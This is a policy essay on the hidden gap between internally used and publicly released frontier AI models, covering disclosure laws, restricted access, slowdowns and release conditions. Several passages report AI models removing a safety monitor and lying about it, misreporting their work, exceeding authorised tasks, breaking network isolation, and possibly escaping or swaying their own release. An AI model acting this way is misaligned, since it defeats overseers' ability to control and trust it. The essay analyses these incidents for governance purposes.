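More frequent access could shorten that delay. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and internal access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR employees can publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact a limited range of information, such as customer data, privileged material, and certain details of model architecture. This right is much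 narrower than its right to redact anything non-public from the November assessment, a separate project.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it assesses, and it depends on their continued cooperation. A government could instead demand the evidence. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report. They could read the redacted evidence in confidence, without passing it to Anthropic's rivals. The public would still have to trust the legislators' account, but the legislators wouldn't depend on Anthropic for access.

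### What the law makes companies report

Companies can stop voluntary disclosure whenever they choose. Three laws require some disclosure, but lawmakers wrote them mainly with released models in mind, and the laws differ in how they treat internal use.

| Law | Duties that can reach an unreleased model | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of any assessments of those risks, by default every three months | The public sees the explanation, and the state's emergency office receives the summaries |
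| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same duties as California's, with faster reporting of serious incidents | The public and a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Developers must notify the EU about the largest models, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect the models from theft, but it is unclear how far this covers a model that never goes on the market | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |

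SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before making a model available to a third party, which the law counts as deployment, but not before letting its own staff use the model. The summaries about internal use go to officials in confidence, so they can help an emergency office plan but can't help software makers.

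The EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Most of the law's duties apply to models placed on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. It isn't clear when the exemption ends for a model that a company calls a research model but uses every day.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identified three gaps in American and European rules that could let internally used models escape oversight. One is uncertainty about whether the rules cover these models. Companies have a reason to classify a model in whichever way carries fewer duties, and a regulator who doesn't know the model exists can't challenge the classification.

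Another gap is that companies assess a model at one point in time, but an internal model keeps changing. Staff can give it new tools, more computing power or permission to work unsupervised, all without training a new model. New models also arrive quickly. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a three-month-old summary describes models that can handle tasks only 60% as long as the newest ones can. If it doubles every two months, the figure is 35%. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a new report whenever a company gives a model substantially more autonomy, instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

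The remaining gap Kwon and Casper describe is that companies know much more about their models than regulators do. METR evaluators with access to private data disagreed with Anthropic's interpretation in its reports, but an official who receives only a summary has nothing to compare it with. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its 2026 revenue rate.

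Incident reports could help, since an incident is harder to interpret favourably than a risk assessment, but California defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported unless it fell under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

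The AI Futures Notes post warns that laws of this kind could widen the gap by making public release harder. Liability for harm, another common proposal, could have the same effect because internal use rarely harms anyone directly. This is a fair objection to any duty that begins only on release. It is weaker against SB 53 than the post suggests, because the post's brief summary of the law omits its duties on internal use. Legislators could meet the objection by tying tests and transparency reports to the date staff first use a model. A company would then gain no legal advantage by keeping the model internal.

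Even a perfect reporting law would close only the gap in knowledge about what withheld models can do. Its benefit would also depend on what officials did with the information. After a confidential warning about hacking, they could help hospitals prepare, or they could fail to act.

### Access for some people, or to some abilities

Some preparation requires using the model, and a company can allow this without a full public release. AI Futures Notes doubts that limited access is enough, and that seems right for broad social awareness, because a few hundred security engineers can't show millions of voters what a model is like.

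The post's doubt is less convincing for software. A handful of companies write the browsers and operating systems that most people use, so one team with early access can protect a very large number of users. Project Glasswing relied on this. The backlog model requires people to do somewhat more than half of their adjusting, and restricted access could plausibly allow that, at least for widely used software with automatic updates.

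Companies have mostly given restricted access to partners that can fix software, because hacking was the danger they had just discovered. But outsiders who already know what they are looking for will miss much of what a model can do. Other kinds of restricted access would prepare other people. A legislator could watch an internal model attempt a month's work in an afternoon, which would probably be more persuasive than a benchmark score. Safety researchers could study how the model misbehaves. Teachers' unions or patient groups could look for problems that a security firm wouldn't think of.

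#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted access to specific model capabilities as well as restricting who could use the model. On 1 September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety rules. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access gradually through its Daybreak programme.

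For most kinds of work, Astra's public release let people adapt by using the model. Programmers and scientists did not have to wait for hospitals to repair their systems. For hacking, only the testers could adapt this way. Their head start continued after the release because the public version's refusals kept the dangerous abilities from other users. It lasts until someone finds a way around the refusals or a rival offers the same abilities without them. Defenders can't know when that will happen, so they have to assume they have little time.

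A split release can also mislead people. Someone who asks the public version of Astra for help with an attack sees a refusal, and may conclude that the model is less capable than it is. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level partly corrects that impression, but a hospital can't learn from the classification which of its machines are most at risk. A split release prepares people best when the company also publishes what the model achieved in tests of the blocked abilities.

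Refusals limit what users can get a model to do, but they do less to limit what it does on its own. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. A company that blocked every hacking request could still have that problem.

A narrower option, which some insiders suggested to Mills, is to sell access through particular products. A chemist might use a strong model through a drug design application but be unable to ask it about anything else. This would spread much of the economic benefit, but it would reveal less about the model than any other kind of access. The chemist would learn a lot about how well the model designs drugs, but nothing about how well it can persuade people or run a business.

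### Slowing what the companies build

Slowing internal development narrows the gap between internal and public models, which disclosure and restricted access do not. In the earlier formula, halving the speed of internal progress has the same effect as halving the release lag. With a four-month lag, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight reduces the gap from 2x to 1.4x without releasing anything sooner. Slower development also gives everyone more time to absorb what is already public.

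This is why AI Futures Notes advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. The American export controls on Fable 5 delayed its public use and, according to the post, may have delayed internal use. They did not delay development, so the next model moved closer to completion while customers waited.

Anthropic accepts part of the reasoning. It told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. Delaying pretraining slows capability gains, although Anthropic did not say by how much.

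AI Futures Notes also doubts that a company could keep a very dangerous model internal permanently. The model might appear safe in tests when it isn't, influence the decision about its own release, or escape. Competition and the model's usefulness would push the company to release it, and someone might steal the weights. The post considers it more promising to intervene earlier, when the company first wants to use a model for AI research. These arguments concern future systems and don't establish that today's models could outmanoeuvre their developers, but competitive pressure and the risk of theft already exist.

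#### Release before use in research

AI Futures Notes and Patel propose slightly different versions of a rule that companies release a model before using it for AI research. The public would then always have access to the models being used to build the next generation, except for any abilities the company blocked. The company might be testing a stronger model, but it couldn't yet use that model to speed up its research.

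The rule slows the company down whenever a model is too dangerous to release, because the company then can't use it for research either. AI Futures Notes suggests that such a model might even be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to release it.

One objection is that internal use lets a company study a model's behaviour before outsiders can use it. The post gives this some weight, but suggests that companies first use new models where less is at stake than in AI research. For instance, a company could let its lawyers or accountants work with a model for a month while keeping it away from training code. This seems sensible, though it might miss misbehaviour that appears only in research.

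The rule would also be hard to enforce. A programmer who asks a model to fix an error in training software is using it for AI research, and a manager who asks it to summarise the results may be too. If a company could exempt such small tasks, thousands of them might add up to most of the benefit. Evaluators inside the company would need to see records of use, and someone would need to decide which tasks count as ordinary office work.

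#### Amodei's waiting period and Pachocki's limits

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used for research would limit the feedback loop that METR observed. The effect of the wait depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers already have.

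Suppose research runs at twice its unaided speed with the newest model and 1.7 times with the previous one. If a new model arrives every four months and researchers must wait three months to use it, their average speed falls from 2 to about 1.8, a slowdown of 11%. If the previous model gives a speed of only 1.3, the slowdown is 26%. The table also includes a company that halves its pace outright. The table's figures are based on a four-month release lag, a doubling time of four months before the slowdown, and a rival four months behind that continues at the old speed.

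| Measure | Slowdown | Gap between internal and public models | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2x | Never |
| Waiting period, previous model nearly as useful | 11% | 1.9x | About 3 years |
| Waiting period, previous model much less useful | 26% | 1.7x | 15 months |
| Development at half speed | 50% | 1.4x | 8 months |

These speeds are invented, but they suggest that a waiting period would set a leading company back only slightly, and so achieve little, as long as each new model is only somewhat more useful than the last. It would slow progress more as models take over more of the research, which is also when slowing progress would matter most. If a company finished its release work during those 60 to 90 days, the public could also have the new model by the time that model started helping to build the next one.

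Pachocki proposes a ceiling instead of a delay. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports a post in which Altman supported the idea. He added that by the time such models are first used, developers should have shared norms for testing them and for challenging the arguments that they are safe. If "first used" includes use by staff, this would move the checks to the right moment.

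A ceiling closes the hidden gap only if companies keep releasing models while they wait. If the best internal model is at the limit and public models are four months behind, ordinary releases would close the gap in four months. If companies kept everything near the limit internal, as some of their employees would prefer, the gap would stop growing but stay open.

#### Competition

A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. As the table shows, development at half speed would use up a four-month lead in eight months. The company would then have to speed up again or let a rival decide what the public gets, and the rival might be less careful. This is the most serious objection to slowing down unilaterally, but it has much less force against small delays, because a company could sustain an 11% slowdown for years.

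Agreement would remove the objection, and there is some support for it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. But METR found that Anthropic was accelerating during the same weeks in which Amodei, its chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down. He may reasonably have been unwilling to go first, but until a company slows down, its rivals can't tell whether its support is sincere or just advertising.

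No other developer had agreed to Pachocki's limits when he published them. Altman linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, committing themselves to better safety standards. The accord gives the companies a place to negotiate, but it isn't legally enforceable, so a company that broke a promise made there would face little more than embarrassment.

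#### Verification

Pachocki named neither an initial limit nor a starting date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, points out that his proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would check. These gaps matter because companies under a ceiling would gain by making a model look worse than it is. A company could choose an unusually difficult test text, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and improve the model through reasoning and other later training, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. The limit would need to cover those later stages too, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

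A limit on training compute would not solve the problem either, though it is probably the easiest kind to check from outside because large computing clusters are hard to hide. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A company could obey a limit on compute growth and still double its pace through better methods and AI assistance.

Verifying a slowdown therefore requires evaluators inside the companies who can see unreleased models' scores and records of what staff use the models for. METR's six employees at Anthropic are a first attempt at this. Rivals would have to trust such evaluators enough to slow down based on their reports, and the evaluators would have to report promptly without revealing how the models work. If every company could redact its evidence as freely as Anthropic did in November, its competitors would have to rely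 on METR's judgment, much as the public does.

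## When the argument justifies release and when it excuses it

A company can defend almost any release by saying that delay would let the hidden gap grow. Whether this is a good reason depends on six conditions, and people with access to the model could check most of them before it comes out:

- The model is well ahead of anything public.
- The exclusivity period will be short.
- The people who must adapt need to use the model, not just read about it.
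- They can adapt before the next model arrives.
- The harm is bounded, and the company can withdraw access.
- The release prepares society more than it speeds up the next model.

### What would settle each condition

A company can check its lead by running its unreleased model and the best public model from any developer on the same tests. Comparing the model only with the company's own last product isn't enough. OpenAI claimed that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time (Seetharaman, Reuters, 1 September 2026), but the hidden gap also depended on how Astra compared with Anthropic's public models. An evaluator with access to Astra would have to make that comparison because, as Inc. Russia points out, companies keep the characteristics of unreleased models secret.

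The length of exclusivity is harder to predict. Rivals' previews give some indication, and an evaluator working inside several companies could say whether any rival was close without naming it. Short exclusivity favours release because the company gains little by waiting, but it also reduces the shock that waiting would cause.

A small trial could show whether people need to use the AI model to adjust to it. A company could give 20 hospitals restricted access and another 20 a detailed written warning, then count the repairs each group makes in a month. In the backlog model, withholding does less harm if people without access adjust somewhat more than half as much as people with it. If the hospitals with access fix 100 flaws, a warning is good enough if the others fix 70, but not if they fix only 20.

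Public access doesn't guarantee awareness either. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Another release may do little to change that perception.

Whether people can adapt in time depends on how fast problems arrive and how fast people deal with them. Anthropic's dashboard gives both rates for open-source flaws, but most other areas have no such figures. A company that relies on this condition should choose a measure in advance, such as the share of serious flaws that users have patched, and say what level it expects before its next release.

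A company can switch off a hosted model, but only once it notices that something is wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened. It has since added monitoring meant to flag abnormal behaviour by its agents within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Spotting one criminal among millions of customers is probably harder than monitoring its own agents. Before a release, the company could have a security team misuse the model and measure how long the monitors take to catch it. Even perfect monitoring wouldn't help against a pathogen that someone had already spread, so the possible harm has to be limited as well.

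The last condition compares how much earlier a model is released with how much sooner the next one arrives as a result. Suppose a company releases a model two months early, and the extra revenue and rivals' copying bring the next model forward by two weeks. People then have six more weeks with the first model before the next one arrives. If the next model arrives three months sooner instead, they have a month less. Nobody has measured well how much early release speeds up the next model, so for now the answer is a judgement.

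Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for failing another. No hidden gap is large enough to justify releasing a model that could start a pandemic. If a model isn't ahead of public ones, the company needs another reason to release it, such as its usefulness.

### Four cases

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Model that finds patchable software flaws | Model that helps make biological weapons | GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal model that speeds up AI research |
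|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead of public models | Sometimes | Uncertain | Probably not | Yes |
| Short exclusivity | Probably | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain, since rivals may hide theirs too |
| People need to use it | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Partly |
| People can adapt in time | Large software makers can, volunteers often can't | No | Only partly | Probably not |
| Bounded harm, access can be withdrawn | Mostly, if hosted | No | Partly | Doubtful |
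| Prepares more than it speeds up | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Judgement | Release with hacking blocked, full access for defenders | Block the ability, release the rest | Don't release, and limit internal use | Disclose its effects and slow its use in research |

#### A model that finds software flaws

The argument for release is strongest in cybersecurity because software makers can use the model to search their own code, and their repairs last. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's "critical" rating means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a narrow window in which people can use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. That window is a good reason to get the model to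 defenders quickly, but a weak one for giving everyone its full hacking abilities. A company should widen access as users install repairs, not on a fixed date. Volunteers who maintain software and can't keep up with the reports they already have need paid help more than a stronger model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra was close to this. OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back larger training runs for future versions until new security requirements were in place. Because the delay slowed some development, it falls at least partly under the exception that AI Futures Notes makes for such delays.

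#### A model that helps make biological weapons

Most of the conditions count against release here, because biological defences take years to build and governments can start on them without the model. Pachocki expects defenders to need powerful AI to invent new protective measures, possibly including defences against engineered pathogens. If so, vetted vaccine researchers should have access to the blocked abilities, but this doesn't require a public release. If the company can't block the dangerous abilities reliably, it should withhold the whole model, even if a rival is about to release one that performs equally well. The rival's release makes withholding pointless only if the rival's model also has weak safeguards.

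#### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the plan because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that tests found more deception than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

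According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in at least one way, as it was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. It also tried to use external tools even when doing so could be unsafe. The two changes may be related, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to get around an obstacle it should have respected. The published reports don't establish this.

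Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 was worse than Astra in some of the same areas. Frequent releases therefore don't ensure that each model is safer than the last, even if each is only slightly more capable.

The overhang argument gives little support for releasing GPT-6.1. The public already had GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between public and withheld capabilities was probably modest, though OpenAI has published no figures to settle this. The model's main fault was misreporting what it had done, which users relying on its reports might never have noticed. Users could have learned to check its work more carefully, but only OpenAI could retrain it. On the published evidence, OpenAI was right to shelve the model. Giving it to a few outside safety researchers would still have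 been useful, because they would have known what to look for.

Internal use is harder to judge. GPT-6.1 could overstep its permissions without anyone misusing it, and a model that does this may be more dangerous inside the company, where it could reach training code or other models' weights. Jain said OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but a lower bar for staff use would be hard to justify for this kind of fault.

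OpenAI did act on internal risks at about the same time. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through network isolation. It now requires all its frontier training environments to be isolated from the internet and assesses safety at several stages of development. It also introduced a system called Control Room, which Inc. Russia says can track and quickly stop the computing jobs that models run.

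OpenAI shelved the model but planned to keep its base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable. Headlines such as *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) called the release cancelled, while Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's account of 18 November described a delay to meet internal standards. A delay fits better with the plan to keep training, though the model eventually released may have a different name.

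#### A model that speeds up AI research

The hidden gap is most worrying when the withheld model helps build its successor, but legislators can learn a good deal about this without using the model. OpenAI said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. If the share of tasks needing intervention fell to a tenth, legislators would know that the feedback loop had become much stronger.

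A full public release would also give rivals the model for their own research. AI Futures Notes, which favours release, concedes that a model would need more capability to take over from inside a company than after a typical public release. This favours withholding, but only to a limited extent, because a model used internally can shape the next model's goals. The best course is probably for the company to slow the model's use in research, publish measurements of its effect there, and release a version that doesn't help with frontier AI research. If the company refuses to slow down, the case for release is stronger, since public experience with the model may be one of the few remaining sources of pressure.

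### Signs of an excuse

Pachocki gives a related argument for speed. The strongest reason he sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defence against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The same danger exists with the overhang argument, and five signs suggest that a company is using it as an excuse:

- It uses the argument for every release, whatever the model.
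- Nobody measures absorption.
- It doesn't disclose stronger unreleased models.
- Its development speeds up in the meantime.
- It never considers slowing down.

OpenAI has argued for gradual release since 2023, so its record is a useful test of whether the argument justifies release or excuses it. Its decisions on both Astra models show that it doesn't release every model on that basis. Its record on absorption is weaker, because its figures on the adoption gap measure how much people use its products, which can rise without any hospital becoming harder to attack.

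OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. Fortune reported in September that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. The public learned about the model because of its role in the attack. OpenAI was more open in November, when it included unreleased work in its perplexity scores.

The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's development has also sped up and that its latest models have had "meaningful design input from AI". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says Pachocki's warning sounds odd coming from the head of research at the company shipping fastest.

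OpenAI did pause some of its work, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and for 11 days in the autumn. Suppose all its development had stopped for those 25 days. If the length of tasks its internal models can handle doubles every four months, they would afterward have handled tasks about 13% shorter than they otherwise could. The real effect was probably smaller because the pauses were partial. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay, but they did little to narrow the gap.

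OpenAI has at least considered slowing down further. It supports international standards for when development should slow or stop, even if this means slower progress in capabilities, and Pachocki says it will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On this sign, OpenAI looked better than Anthropic at the time. OpenAI's failure to measure absorption is harder to excuse, because it could measure this without revealing anything about how it builds its models.

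### Altman's argument about unused computing power

A company's later behaviour can also show how seriously it takes its own argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that developing AGI sooner could make the transition to more powerful systems slower and safer, because developers would have fewer spare chips for scaling up the first AGI. He also thought shorter timelines might make coordination easier.

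In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that this plan would increase the overhang he had said he feared. It said he was unlikely to raise the full amount, but pointed out that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

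The charge doesn't depend on whether chips or algorithms are the main obstacle to AGI. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year, and developers are waiting for better algorithms. Finding those algorithms three years earlier would leave developers with an eighth as many chips for scaling up the first AGI. A programme that made the chip stock eight times larger would cancel that reduction. If developers are waiting for chips, more chips bring AGI sooner, and if chip production keeps growing faster afterward, developers can also scale up the first system more quickly.

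A large stock of chips could allow a sudden jump even if companies put every chip to work as soon as it is made, because they can move chips from serving customers to running a new model. The defence that such chips aren't "unused" is still partly right, since developers could train gradually larger models and learn from each.

Altman publicly replied to critics of the plan that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail. The critics' complaints included the enormous amounts of energy, water and minerals the plan would require (Fortune, 2024). Altman's reply doesn't answer the overhang charge, though he may not have had it in mind.

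Pachocki later gave a different reason for OpenAI's interest in computing power. He said that after seeing consistent returns to scale around 2017, the company sought far more computing than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. This reason predates the 2023 argument and doesn't depend on overhang. The 2023 essay also said it might become important for leading developers to agree to limit the growth of computing used for new models. Developers could keep such a limit while chip production grew, but the plan would have made the limit harder to keep.

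The charge of inconsistency is therefore strong. Concern about overhang didn't stop Altman from pursuing a plan that would probably have made it worse. That doesn't show that the argument was wrong, or that he didn't believe it in 2023. Obsolete credits OpenAI for publishing its reasoning and invites Altman to say whether he has changed his mind. Similarly, a company that releases models to avoid a hidden gap can be judged by whether it also slows the internal work that widens the gap.

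### Withholding as an excuse

A company can also cite safety as its reason for withholding a model when it mainly wants to protect its lead. Its staff can keep using the model while rivals can neither buy it nor copy it. That motive is more likely if the company puts no new limits on internal use, keeps outside evaluators away, or never says what would have to change before a release. It is also more likely if the company drops its safety concern as soon as a rival releases a similar model, although such a release can legitimately change the decision by making further delay less useful.

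Motives for withholding are often mixed. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1-preview model to avoid pressure to train that reasoning directly, which could have taught the model to hide bad intentions. He adds in a footnote that preventing distillation was a secondary reason. This commercial motive doesn't make the safety reason false. One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a narrower restriction would serve the safety purpose equally well. OpenAI could hide the reasoning from customers and still show it to outside safety researchers.

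The losses a developer accepts are also evidence of its motives. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched its competing Sonnet 5.5. That timing makes a purely commercial explanation less plausible, though OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. OpenAI also published its perplexity scores, the kind of data that leading developers usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times.

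Mills's sources fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. Sales give executives a reason to release a model too early, but a lead in research gives them a reason to withhold it. A company can make it harder to excuse either choice when the motive is commercial. It can publish its conditions for release and for internal use before it knows how the model performs, and let an outside evaluator check whether the model meets them.
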